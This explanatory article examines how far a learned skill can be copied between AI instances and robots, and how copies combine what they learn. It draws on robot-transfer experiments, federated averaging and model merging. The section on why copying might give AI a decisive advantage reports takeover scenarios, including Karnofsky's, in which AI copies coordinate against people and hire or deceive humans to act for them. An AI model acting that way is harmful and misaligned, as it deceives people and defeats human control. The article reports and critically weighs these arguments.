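# Instant copying of learned skill across AI instances and its limits

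## What is copied when one AI's skill is given to another?

Skill copying in artificial intelligence (AI) is the transfer of a learned ability from one system to another by duplicating files. Most AI systems today are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the program does its task well. An engineer who copies the file of numbers and runs it on a second machine has a second system with the same ability, for a tiny fraction of the cost of training. Some researchers consider this one reason advanced AI could overpower people. However, much skilled work takes place in hospitals, factories, streets and homes, where what works varies from place to place.

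Suppose a company trains a robot to load the dishwasher in one kitchen, then copies everything it has learned to a thousand robots in other homes. Such training already happens. *Helix Loads the Dishwasher*, from the American robot maker Figure, describes how a model that could already fold towels and sort packages learned to load plates and glasses from additional data, with no new algorithms. Start-ups have begun to test humanoid robots for home use, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026), but experts expect wider adoption to take years.

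### Where a learned skill sits

The numbers inside a neural network are its weights. To train the dishwasher robot, engineers record demonstrations in which a person steers the robot through the task while it logs its camera images and movements. A training program then feeds the network an image, compares the network's movement with the recorded one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the recorded movement more likely. *SPACE* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard form of this objective, which is to find the weights θ that maximize the sum of log π_θ(a | o) over all the recordings. Here o is what the robot observed, a is the recorded action, and π_θ(a | o) is the probability that a network with weights θ gives to that action. After training, the weights hold the skill, although nobody could identify which ones concern plates.

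An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own inputs. A thousand robots running the same weights are a thousand instances. Running an instance usually doesn't change its weights, but its context changes from moment to moment. The context is the working memory of instructions, recent images and other material that the network takes in along with the present observation. If a plate slips, a capable model can grip the next one harder while images of the slip are still in context, but it loses that lesson when the context is cleared.

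Stored memory consists of notes, images or records in ordinary files, which outlast the context and leave the weights unchanged. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes three operations. The system forms a memory from what has happened, usually as a summary rather than a full recording. It revises the store by merging duplicates, resolving conflicts and discarding what has little use. It also retrieves whatever is relevant to the current task and adds it to the context. A note that the lower rack sticks helps only if the system finds it when the rack sticks. One reason to keep such a store is speed, since changing weights takes too long for learning on the fly, as *Revolutionizing Long-Term Memory in AI* (2026) points out. New training can also overwrite old knowledge, whereas external memory can keep a record in its original form, an advantage that *A Survey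 of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) stresses.

"The robot has learned to load the dishwasher" may describe a change in the weights, in the notes, or (briefly) in the context of one instance. *Externalise the Memory* (Tu, 2026) used a simulated robot arm that had to bring its hand within five centimetres of a cube. A teacher model wrote itself a short lesson after each attempt and looked up lessons from similar situations before the next. Tu trained further models on the teacher's behaviour, then ran one of them with and without the teacher's saved lessons, keeping the weights identical. The lessons added 34 percentage points to its success rate. Trying to get the lessons into the weights by training on behaviour they had shaped gained only one point over a control, though the test was too small to exclude a modest benefit. Tu concludes that weights readily take up a correction that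 holds on average, while a correction that depends on the situation works better as a note. On a second, harder task the lessons added six points, which could be chance. These results come from one simulated arm and a very simple skill, but copying the weights without the notes may lose a good part of what a robot has learned.

### What goes across and what stays

A full copy exactly reproduces the weights, the code that runs them and the saved notes. The code includes settings that are easy to overlook, such as how many movements the robot makes before it looks at a new image. In *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints*, Hwang, Seo and Won (2026) ran several downloadable vision-language-action models (networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements) in simulation. With the weights unchanged, reducing the number of movements between images lowered X-VLA's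 score by about 25 percentage points and raised π0.5's by about five.

Copying a skill does not copy the body it was learned with. Hwang and colleagues also swapped only the simulated robot's gripper for a different commercial one, and X-VLA's successes fell from 116 in 120 trials to 3. The new gripper could lift the bowl when the researchers scripted the grasp. They then kept the old gripper's mechanics and changed only how it looked to the wrist camera, and X-VLA went from 89 successes in 100 trials to none. Evidently, part of what X-VLA had learned was what its gripper looked like. Other models lost more from the change in mechanics than from the change in looks, so keeping any one feature of the body the same would not protect the skill in every model.

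A copied skill can fail even when both robots are the same model. Lee and colleagues tested two real arms of one model, manufactured in 2022 and 2024 and running the same control software. They recorded a sequence of commands on the arm that had supplied the demonstrations, then replayed it fifty times on each arm. The hand strayed 6.3 millimetres from the recorded path on that arm and 32.6 millimetres on the other. A network trained to move a box onto a desk succeeded 98% of the time on the arm that had supplied its training data and 18% on the other. The researchers attributed the difference to wear, variation in manufacture and details of the setup such as cable tension.

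Their remedy separates what can be copied from what must be measured on each arm. The network outputs the displacement Δp that the hand should make, rather than motor commands. This displacement means the same thing on any arm, and a small formula, u = WΔp + b, converts it into a command u for a particular arm. Fitting W and b takes about a minute of random movements, and the system keeps correcting them as it works. Success on the second arm rose to 84%. However, each arm needs its own minute of measurement, because the values fitted to one arm are of no use on the next.

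Such values are called calibration, the measured relation between a machine's sensor and motor readings and physical reality. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team (2026) warns in *Physical AI*, a monograph on robots and similar systems, that calibration values cannot be copied between machines merely because the parts share a name. The values also become inaccurate as gripper pads wear down and camera mounts shift. How much a shifted camera matters depends on the method. In *Shadow* (2025), a technique that requires the camera's exact position and angle, random errors of around one centimetre and five degrees cut success with a mug from 98% to 64%, and errors twice as large cut it to 20%.

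Copying a skill does not transfer the surroundings or the permissions either. When a reporter for MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) let remotely steered cleaning robots into an apartment, the bedroom and bathroom were off limits. A rule like that belongs to one household, and a robot that applied it in the next would be following somebody else's wishes. The copies also lose the help of people who know the place. Somebody in the first kitchen can say that the dishwasher door needs a shove, or that the thin glasses get washed by hand. If the first robot did well partly because that person stepped in at the right moments, the copies will do worse, and comparing files could not reveal why.

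### An apprentice by comparison

A human expert cannot hand over a skill as a file. A cook training a kitchen hand explains, demonstrates, watches and corrects, perhaps for months, and the learner rebuilds the skill in a different body with some of it missing. Much of the difficulty comes from tacit knowledge, which people can use but have not written down or cannot write down, such as how firmly to hold a wet glass. According to MarketWatch, no existing data shows a machine the best way to grip a cup, which is why the cleaning company sells its service cheaply and records the homes it cleans.

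The difficulty of putting skills into words has always slowed human teaching, and copying weights partly avoids it. Once a kitchen robot has learned the right grip, its weights can be copied to every other robot without anyone having to describe the grip. Copying does not transfer tacit knowledge that never entered the training data, such as whatever the people in the first robot's kitchen were doing without noticing.

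An apprentice has one advantage over a robot given a copied skill, which is that the slow process of learning also fits the skill to the learner's body and workplace. People usually learn a trade with their own hands, and often in the place where they will later practise it. The robot receives a skill that was fitted to another robot's arm and another family's kitchen.

### What should survive in a thousand kitchens

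A site is a place where someone uses a skill, in this case one kitchen. Site-to-site variation means the differences between sites that change what works there. The spacing of the prongs in the dishwasher rack counts, because Figure says these racks leave only about a centimetre of tolerance. The colour of the kitchen walls should not count, though it might for a badly trained robot.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. A robot that practised on white plates in daylight faces it when somebody leaves a black pan in the sink at night. It can also happen at the same site, for example when a knock moves the camera. In *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies* (2025), a humanoid robot had to pick up a plate, pass it from one hand to the other and slide it into a dishwasher rack. The best method tested got the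 plate into the rack in 70% of trials under familiar conditions. Every method did much worse under unfamiliar conditions, and two almost never got the plate in.

The long tail consists of the many kinds of event that are each rare but together common enough to matter. The Toyota Research Institute (2019) gave the example of a mug that a child makes for a parent. The mug is unique, but nearly every kitchen contains a unique object of some kind.

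Some parts of the dishwasher skill should survive copying because they depend on dishes and gravity, which are much the same everywhere. These parts include recognising a plate, lifting it by the rim, turning a glass over without dropping it and trying again after a failed grasp. Some evidence supports this. The robot in *Kitchen Robotic Manipulation utilizing Foundation Models* (2026) moved dishes from sink to dishwasher, stacked cups and picked crockery out of sinks, and succeeded in 259 of 296 trials with no retraining for the particular kitchen. *SEAR* (2026) offers similar evidence from an AI agent that practised robot tasks and built a library of its own code. Outside the practice tasks, the general routines for control and grasping still helped, but solutions written for a single task did not. Overall success still fell, from 94.4% on the familiar tasks to 66.0% when the researchers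 introduced hardware faults and 47.7% when they altered the scene.

The position of the dishwasher, the exact slot for each plate and the rules of the household should not be copied. But training does not separate these details from the general skill. If every demonstration comes from one kitchen, the data does not distinguish facts about dishwashers in general from facts about that particular one, and the same weights absorb both. Demonstrations from many kitchens would help to separate them, which is one reason to merge what different copies learn.

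### Three questions about a copied skill

A robot that receives an identical copy of the file may still be unable to do the job. Three questions need separate answers: whether the copy has the skill, whether the skill works at the new site, and whether anyone knows that it works.

Whether the copy has the skill can be settled almost entirely by checking its weights, code, settings and notes against the original's. If they all match, the copy would behave as the original does in the original's circumstances. Lee and colleagues' second arm had the skill in this sense, but it failed four times out of five.

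Whether a copied skill works at a new site depends on the site as much as on the copy. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI systems on real robots at 124 sites, including offices, libraries, factories and homes. Without training for the particular task, no system got above 13% success in any category of task. In a separate set of tests, the researchers first recorded 100 demonstrations of each task, at the test site and on the same type of setup, and trained the models on them. One model, π0.5, then completed 84% of trials with a single research arm and about 94% with a two-armed robot, though no model completed any task on a humanoid. The two sets of tests used different tasks, and evaluators were free to invent hard ones for the first, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to local data. Still, the results show that a model's low score on arrival is not necessarily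 the most it can achieve there.

Verification means gathering enough evidence that a skill is safe or reliable at a site. A good record elsewhere is a poor substitute. Nguyen and colleagues found that models' ranking before local training did little to predict their ranking after it. Careful researchers therefore test on machines that were not used in the learning. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of learning across 96 robots, tested two further units of the same model, with 60 trials per task on each, because even robots of one model differ in hardware and calibration. For companies that update whole fleets, *Physical AI* recommends supervised trials on a small group of robots first, with separate results for each combination of hardware and software, because a better average can hide worse performance with one version of the gripper.

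Even 120 trials is not many. The Toyota Research Institute asked what a family would make of a robot that broke one dish a week. If the family loads thirty dishes a day, that robot breaks one dish in 210 on average, and a test of 120 dishes would show no breakages more than half the time. Sending the skill to a thousand kitchens might take an afternoon, but learning whether it breaks a dish a week in each of them would take weeks of observation in every kitchen, unless results from one kitchen are evidence about the others. How strong that evidence is depends on how similar the kitchens are.

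## Why do some researchers think copying gives AI a decisive advantage?

Training a thousand people takes longer than checking a copied skill in a thousand kitchens, and several well-known researchers think this difference could decide who ends up in control. Geoffrey Hinton, a University of Toronto computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gives it as a main reason for his alarm. He had been trying to make neural networks run on analog hardware, which computes with continuously varying voltages instead of ones and zeros. Early in 2023, he concluded that networks on ordinary digital computers were a better form of computation than the brain. In an October 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he told the television host Jon Stewart that this was because "they can share better."

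### Digital and mortal computation

Digital chips are built to produce identical results from the same instructions, so the same model can run on any of them. This uniformity requires a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton contrasts this with mortal computation, in which a machine learns to use the electrical quirks of its own hardware, as brains do. Such a machine could run on very little power, but its weights would suit only that hardware, and its knowledge would be lost when the hardware failed. It could pass on that knowledge only by having a younger machine imitate its outputs, which Hinton compares to education and calls slow and painful.

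The boundary between mortal and copyable machines may be less sharp than that. *Hinton* (the gears to ascension, 2023), a pseudonymous forum post about the idea, suggests that engineers could make an inexact copy of a mortal machine and then train the copy on the original's outputs, which might work better than imitation alone. A robot belongs partly in each category, because its weights run identically on any suitable computer but each arm needs its own calibration.

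Digital models can also share what they learn after being copied. In Hinton's standard example, a thousand copies of one network each read a different part of the internet. Each copy calculates how to change its connection strengths (its weights) to learn from what it read, and then all the copies adopt the average of those changes, though this procedure has its own difficulties. Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), a summary of one of his lectures, includes his comparison with a university where a thousand students each take a different course and all end up knowing the content of all thousand courses.

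### A sentence against a trillion weights

In a June 2025 interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett, also transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton said that a sentence carries perhaps 100 bits of information and that people are lucky to exchange 10 bits a second. Copies of a network can share information by averaging a trillion weights, so he concludes that the copies are billions of times better at it than people.

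In another interview, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton puts a single exchange at around a trillion bits, or one bit per weight. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A trillion bits is as much information as ten billion sentences, which would take a person speaking at 10 bits a second more than 3,000 years to say. In practice, engineers often use 16 bits for each weight, so a file of a trillion weights takes up two terabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits a second can transfer that in under half an hour. A household connection of 100 megabits a second takes about two days, which is still far shorter than an apprenticeship.

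These figures measure the size of the message, which can be far larger than the lesson in it. Suppose a robot discovers that the lower rack of a dishwasher sticks. Training on that experience might shift every one of its trillion weights slightly, yet the robot has learned something that fits in a short sentence. Information theory makes the point exact. Let K be the facts about the kitchen, D what the robot observed there, and U the change in weights computed from D. If the robot knew nothing about this kitchen beforehand, then

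I(K; U) ≤ I(K; D),

where I is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. However many weights change, the change cannot reveal more about the kitchen than the robot's cameras and sensors picked up. The comparison also undersells sentences, which can be short because the listener already knows so much. "Wash the thin glasses by hand" is well under 100 bits and can settle what somebody does for years.

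Hinton's comparison is therefore a good measure of how easily copies can pass on what they have already learned. It matters most for tacit knowledge, which is hard to convey in sentences. It doesn't measure how quickly a copy learns something new, or whether the lesson is right for the copies that receive it. His examples mostly avoid the second problem because the copies are reading. A web page about Slovenian tax deadlines, a subject from his lecture, has the same content whichever copy reads it. But if a thousand robots absorbed the lesson from the sticky rack as a general rule, they would shove racks that slide perfectly well.

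### Numbers, speed and intelligence

Hinton's argument is about sharing, but other writers emphasize other benefits of copying, and their arguments often depend on more than copying. The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed ten advantages of digital minds in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Three of them come from copying. Software can quickly be copied to fill all the available hardware, while a human child starts out remembering nothing its parents learned. Copies with a common goal avoid the conflicts of purpose that hamper human groups. Copies can also share memories, and Bostrom imagines a billion of them synchronizing so that each knows whatever any of them learned in the previous hour. That would pool about 114,000 years of experience every hour. He adds that machines of different designs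 could not easily exchange memories directly, because that requires a common format.

Copying would be an advantage even if every kitchen were different. If a billion copies each learned one kitchen and shared what they learned, a replacement robot could arrive at any of those kitchens already knowing it. A kitchen that no copy had visited would be new, except where it resembled the others.

The other advantages Bostrom lists do not depend on copying. One is speed. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a processor runs through about two billion cycles. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, combines speed with copying. He describes millions of instances that each work at 10 to 100 times human speed, so that a million would do the work of 10 to 100 million people. He concedes that the response time of the physical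 world may hold them back. How much depends on the share of a job that consists of waiting. If that share is p, and the AI does everything else s times faster, the whole job goes 1/(p + (1 − p)/s) times faster, a rule known in computing as Amdahl's law. When half the job is waiting, an AI that does the rest a hundred times faster than a person finishes in slightly more than half the time. Extra copies can wait in many places at once, which helps with a survey of a thousand dishwashers, but they cannot shorten the month it takes one dishwasher to develop a slow leak.

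In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, AI risk writer Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat humanity without being faster or smarter than people. He assumes that the first human-level AI can do roughly anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. Training such a system would take far more computing than running it. If training takes C units of computing and one copy uses r units a year, the same machines can afterwards run C/r copies for a year. Using estimates by researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky puts that number at several hundred million, or 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and grow into the billions. He thinks a population that large, with human-like skills, would threaten civilization if its members coordinated against people.

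Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put less weight on copying. They count it among the advantages of machines in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), but their main claim is that a mind much better than ours at prediction and planning would find ways to win that people had not foreseen. Yudkowsky also thinks such a mind would need very little evidence. His essay *That Alien Message* (2008) imagines a superintelligence that is already considering general relativity as a hypothesis after seeing three frames of video of a falling apple. On that view, an AI would need only a few glances to learn a new kitchen. But three frames could reveal so much because apples fall by the same law everywhere. Which glasses a family washes by hand is arbitrary, so even a perfect reasoner would have to see it or be told.

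The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the idea of copying most literally. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), he asks what Google could do with a million copies of its best engineers, with their skills, judgment and tacit knowledge intact. The firm could copy whole teams that work well together, and a central AI could absorb what every copy learned. Human companies cannot copy themselves this way because they consist of people. Patel puts only 25% confidence in this picture. The example of the engineers is easier to believe than another of his, a copy of Elon Musk working as a mechanic at a car dealership, where each car has its own history of wear and repair. The engineers would share one employer and much the same code, so what one copy learned about the code would be true for the others.

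### The argument in four steps

None of these authors sets the argument out in quite this form, but what they claim for copying comes down to four steps:

1. A skill need be learned only once.
2. Copying it to other instances costs almost nothing.
3. The copy works where it lands.
4. Whatever is left to learn there, the copy learns quickly and shares with the rest.

If all four hold, an AI that acquires a skill anywhere will soon have it everywhere, and no human workforce could keep up.

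Copying a trained AI avoids repeating the practice that produced its skill, though someone still has to pay for the computers that run the copies, and for bodies if they are robots. How much practice this saves depends on how much each copy must adapt to its new site. If a job takes L hours to learn from scratch and each copy needs a further a hours to adapt, then n people need nL hours of practice in total, while n copies need L + na. For a job with L = 1,000 at a thousand sites, copies that need no adaptation require a thousandth of the practice that people do. If each site takes ten hours of adaptation, people need about 91 times as much practice as the copies, and if each takes 500 hours, they need about twice as much. As the number of sites grows, this ratio approaches L/a, so adding more copies eventually barely increases it.

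Step three means that *a* is close to zero, and step four means that it is small and shrinks as the copies share what they find. The value of *a* varied across the robot experiments. Lee and colleagues' second arm needed about a minute of measurement, while the models that Nguyen and colleagues tested did well only after 100 local demonstrations of each task. Verification at each site also adds to *a*.

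### Where the sceptics disagree

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He pointed out that much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", and that the people on the spot cannot pass it all to a central planner. Digital copying weakens the second point, because a central AI of the kind Patel imagines could take in far more from its copies than any planner could get from written reports. But some copy still has to be on the spot to learn the circumstances, and has to learn them again when they change.

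*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known recent case that AI will spread slowly, which counts against step four. It separates the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products and from their adoption, and argues that fast progress in the first need not speed up the others. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and working practices around them, which took decades of experimentation in one industry after another. Where mistakes are dangerous, developers also have to release a system in stages and learn from each one, as robotaxi companies have done.

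The comparison with electrification counts less against a firm made up entirely of AI. Part of the delay in electrification came from people who had to be persuaded, retrained or replaced, whereas Patel's firm could reorganise itself overnight. It would still need to find out which arrangement of the factory worked. Patel accepts something close to this when he writes that a rival could clone Tesla's engineers but would still lack the millions of hours of driving on which Tesla trained its software. He also expects that firms will still need the slow test of profit and loss to learn whether their internal plans are any good.

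In a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (quoted in [8]), the computer scientist Ernest Davis questions the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. The same doubt applies to a large gain in numbers. Copying surgeons would help enormously in a hospital that is short of them, but it would not speed up treatment in one that is waiting for test results.

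Even Hinton expects physical skill to lag. He told Bartlett that it would be a long time before AI was as good as people at physical manipulation, and that plumbing would be a good career to bet on. The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk* reports his view that networks could learn much faster if they manipulated the physical world. The lag he expects is compatible with his view of sharing, because a robot would have to do the manipulating before networks could share what was learned.

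### Skills that hardly depend on place

For some skills, step three is already close to true. A valid mathematical proof is valid everywhere, so a copied mathematician loses nothing by moving. Programming skill transfers almost as well. Every company has its own code and habits, but an AI can read the code directly and often find out within minutes, by running a test, whether a change works. Financial trading skill also transfers well, because copies in different cities can trade in the same market, although a million copies with the same strategy would compete away one another's profits. Laboratory science transfers only partly, because the reasoning can be copied but equipment and samples differ between laboratories.

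This matters for the fear that AI could overpower people, because Karnofsky's scenario begins with such skills. His copies write software, trade and do research over the internet. They can hire or deceive people to act for them in particular places, so they could still do harm without local know-how. But the scenario later involves factories, robots and military equipment, where the copies, or the people working for them, would have to make things work at actual sites. Hinton told Bartlett that an AI that took over would need people "for a while" to run the power stations. How long it would need them depends on steps three and four.

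## Can copies that learn different things combine what they learned?

Sending one robot's weights to a thousand others takes only a file transfer, but combining what those copies then learn in their own kitchens is harder because each copy's weights change differently. Engineers can average the copies' changes at every step of training, let the copies train alone and average the results, or pool their raw data and train one new model.

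A small example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a model's only weight, w, is the sideways correction in centimetres that a robot makes as it lowers a plate into a dishwasher rack. The right correction is 1 in kitchen A and −1 in kitchen B. Misalignment matters more in A, so the error there is 9(w − 1)², compared with (w + 1)² in B. A copy trained only in A settles at w = 1 and one trained only in B settles at w = −1, so each has zero error in its own kitchen.

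### Averaging at every step

The closest form of sharing is the one in Hinton's example, where all the copies adopt the average of the changes that each calculates from its own data. A server does the averaging and sends the new weights to every copy before any of them takes another step. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, write the update as

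w ← w − η Σ (n_k / n) g_k,

where g_k is the gradient (the slope of the error) that copy k computes from its n_k examples, n is the total number of examples and η is the size of the step. The result is exactly the step that a single computer would have taken with all the data in front of it.

The slopes in the two kitchens are 18(w − 1) and 2(w + 1). Their average is 10w − 8, which is zero at w = 0.8. With a step size of 0.05, copies that start at zero move to 0.4, then 0.6, then 0.7, and so on towards 0.8, where the total error is 3.6, the lowest that any single value of w can achieve. Training one new model on the pooled data from both kitchens also ends at 0.8, because it minimizes the same total.

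The drawback of averaging at every step is the amount of data that must be sent. At 10 gigabits a second, each exchange of a trillion weights would take nearly half an hour, so a training run of 50,000 steps would spend about two and a half years on sending alone. Data centres have much faster links than this between their machines, but robots in people's homes do not.

### Averaging copies that have trained apart

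Federated averaging reduces the traffic by letting copies take many steps between exchanges. In each round, a server sends the current weights to a random selection of devices, each device trains on its own data, and the server averages the weights that come back. McMahan and colleagues at Google designed it for phones, whose owners may not want to upload their photos and messages. The method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than averaging at every step.

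Averaging the weights of two neural networks can produce a network that performs poorly, because the two may store the same skill in different places. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to read handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images. The average of two networks performed poorly if they had started from different random weights, but if they had started from the same weights, it did better on the full set of images than either network alone. Copies of one AI meet this condition because they always share a starting point, unlike independently built AIs.

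But a shared start doesn't help in the two kitchens. The average of 1 and −1 is 0, where the total error is 10. Giving A's copy to both kitchens would have produced an error of 4. If the original robot also had w = 0, averaging erases everything both copies learned. Averaging more often reduces the error. With the same step size as before, copies that average every ten steps eventually settle at about w = 0.21, with an error of 7.1, and copies that average every five steps settle at about 0.42, with an error of 5.1.

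Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, call this client drift. Each client (a device with its own data) moves towards the weights that suit it best, and the average of those weights is generally not the best set for all the clients together. The researchers divided a collection of handwritten characters among 100 simulated devices and counted the rounds of averaging that a simple classifier needed to reach 50% accuracy. When every device had a similar mixture of characters, the classifier needed 83 rounds with one pass through the local data per round, but only 4 with twenty passes. When they sorted the characters so that devices saw different ones, it needed 258 rounds with one pass per round, and with twenty passes it had not reached 50% after 1,000 rounds. When a tenth of each device's data came from a common mixture, the classifier needed only 18 rounds with twenty passes.

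In their remedy, also called SCAFFOLD, each device estimates how its own direction differs from the average and corrects its steps for the difference. With sorted characters and twenty passes, this reached the target in 266 rounds. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) explains that the ideal correction makes every device converge on the same optimum. For the kitchens, that optimum is still 0.8. Correcting the drift finds the best compromise, but the robot in kitchen B still puts the plate nearly two centimetres from where it should go.

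Recent work on large language models is more encouraging. In DiLoCo, a method explained in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), copies train alone for many steps before averaging their changes. With up to eight copies, the result has matched ordinary training on web text. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that such methods hold up when the copies' data differ and work better as models grow. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) reports that a newer version also tolerates partial hardware failures and a mixture of chips. But text is probably a favourable case. French and English pages have little in common, but one set of weights can learn both without conflict because any page shows which language it is in, whereas nothing in the kitchen example tells the model which rack it is facing.

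### Merging specialists

Model merging usually means averaging once, after copies of a model have trained for different jobs. Engineers subtract the original weights from each specialist's weights to get its task vector, the record of everything that training changed. They then average the task vectors, scale the result and add it to the original model:

θ_merged = θ_base + c · (τ₁ + … + τ_K)/K.

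Here θ_base is the original set of weights, τ_k is the task vector of specialist k, and c sets how much of the average to add.

Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, merged a model specialized in mathematics with one specialized in coding. The two models scored 84.4% and 81.8% on a test of school mathematics problems, but the model made by plainly averaging their weights scored 22.0%. The specialists had changed the same weights in different directions, so averaging canceled part of each change, a problem called interference. Of the 22 merges they studied, 7 scored far below the original model and 15 did no harm.

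The repair shrinks the averaged change most in the layers where the specialists disagree most. It brought the mathematics score back to 81.4%, but left a change only about 2% the size of the plain average. Across six tests, the repaired model scored 67.8%, against 68.0% for the original model with no specialist training. On a harder mathematics test, it scored 30.2%, against 53.6% for the specialist. So the repair mainly restored what the original model could already do, and much of the specialist's skill was lost.

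Merging copies becomes riskier the longer they train separately. The same researchers trained one copy of a small model on Japanese web pages and another on biomedical abstracts. After each had trained on a billion tokens (word fragments), merging them did no harm. Further training at a higher learning rate made each copy better at its own subject, but the merged model then scored 20.3 percentage points below the original.

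Some merges combine skills. In *Learning Not To Interfere*, Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues (2026) started with a network that read house numbers with 97.6% accuracy. Adding the task vectors of seven other image specialists cut its accuracy to 41.0%. They then retrained those seven so that each kept its answers on its own images but behaved like the original model on the other specialists' images. With the retrained specialists' vectors added instead, the network's accuracy was 94.9%. Language models merged after the same preparation did slightly better on average than the five specialists that went into them, whose subjects included coding, mathematics and safety. The method works by limiting the effect of each specialist's training to inputs from its own task. It needs examples from the other specialists' tasks, so someone has to know those tasks in advance and share some data.

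Without such preparation, gains are usually small. For each of four models, *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) merged different selections from twelve publicly available specialists. Only the oldest and simplest merging method reliably beat the original model, generally by less than 1%. This is closer to the situation of a company whose robots have each learned from whatever kitchen they worked in.

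### Pooling the data and keeping old lessons

Instead of averaging finished copies, companies can pool the raw data by having every robot upload its recordings and training one model on all of them. They then have to move and store a great deal of video from people's homes, and retrain whenever enough new material arrives. Training only on the new material can undo earlier learning. A copy that learns kitchen A and then trains only in kitchen B moves from w = 1 to w = −1, and its error in A rises from 0 to 36.

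Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues taught a language model 1,000 trivia facts one after another, then tested it on a different set of questions. Its score dropped by 89% when training could change all the weights. The drop was 71% with LoRA, a common technique that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. The researchers limited the drop to 11% by giving the model a large bank of memory slots and changing only the few most specific to each new fact. In a follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), training all the weights also severely damaged reasoning.

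Forgetting now looks more manageable than those figures suggest. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) finds that ordinary training causes far less forgetting than earlier studies reported, as long as engineers choose settings to protect old abilities as well as to improve new ones. Replay, which mixes earlier material into the new training, also works well. In the hardest test in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), training on a series of tasks lowered a model's score on the earlier ones by 13.93 points. A replay budget of 10%, using the model's own outputs, reduced the drop to 0.65 points, and a budget of 1% reduced it to 2.29.

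Studies disagree more about whether reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, causes forgetting. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting in large robot models that learned one task after another this way, but *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) found catastrophic forgetting in models that work with images and text. Replay is the safer choice for a developer who still has the old data. Replay was possible in *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) because the original model's makers had published its training data.

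### Telling the model where it is

Even a model that forgets nothing must use the same w in both kitchens unless its input identifies the kitchen. Suppose the input includes s, which is 1 in kitchen A and −1 in kitchen B, and the model calculates w = a + bs. Training on data from both kitchens then gives a = 0 and b = 1, so the correction is 1 in A and −1 in B.

| Approach | w in kitchen A | w in kitchen B | Total error |
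|---|---|---|---|
| Average of copies trained apart | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| A's copy used in both | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Joint training, kitchen unknown | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| One model that knows the kitchen | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The two copies had each learned a lesson that was correct in its own kitchen. Averaging conflicting lessons destroys both, so the model has to keep them apart by context. If its input identifies the kitchen, even federated averaging works, and when each copy trains fully between exchanges, every round of averaging halves the remaining distance to the right answer. A clear view of the rack can identify the kitchen as well as an address can, provided the training data show which views go with which correction.

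### Sharing notes and modules

Another way to keep lessons apart is to leave the shared weights alone and exchange small additions to them. *Lightweight Learner for Shared Knowledge Lifelong Learning* (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system. Every agent has the same frozen image-recognition network. For each new task, an agent trains a small module that sits on top of the network, then sends it to all the others with a summary of the images it is meant for. The module and summary together take up less than two megabytes. When an agent receives an image, it compares the image with the summaries to guess which task the image belongs to, then loads the module for that task.

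The researchers tested this on 102 tasks, including recognising flowers and types of room. After sharing, every agent could do all of them, with an average accuracy of 67% to 72% depending on the version. When a single network learned the tasks in sequence, accuracy was 8.9% with a well-known method for protecting old weights and 35.3% with rehearsal of stored images. Dividing the work among 51 agents made learning almost exactly 51 times faster, so Hinton's comparison to a university of a thousand students is fair for this kind of sharing.

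Adding modules never makes an existing one worse, so SKILL lost accuracy as tasks accumulated because it sometimes chose the wrong module. With all 102 tasks in the library, the better of two selection methods picked correctly 87.1% of the time. The straight line that the researchers fitted to the other method's results would reach about 35% at 500 tasks, although the trend may not stay linear that far out. A robot that always works in one place could be told which module to load, but in an unfamiliar kitchen it would have to guess, and perhaps none of the modules would fit. Freezing the shared network also means that nothing the agents learn improves the part they all depend on. They can still borrow from one another to some extent, since starting a new module from the weights for similar objects often made learning faster and more accurate.

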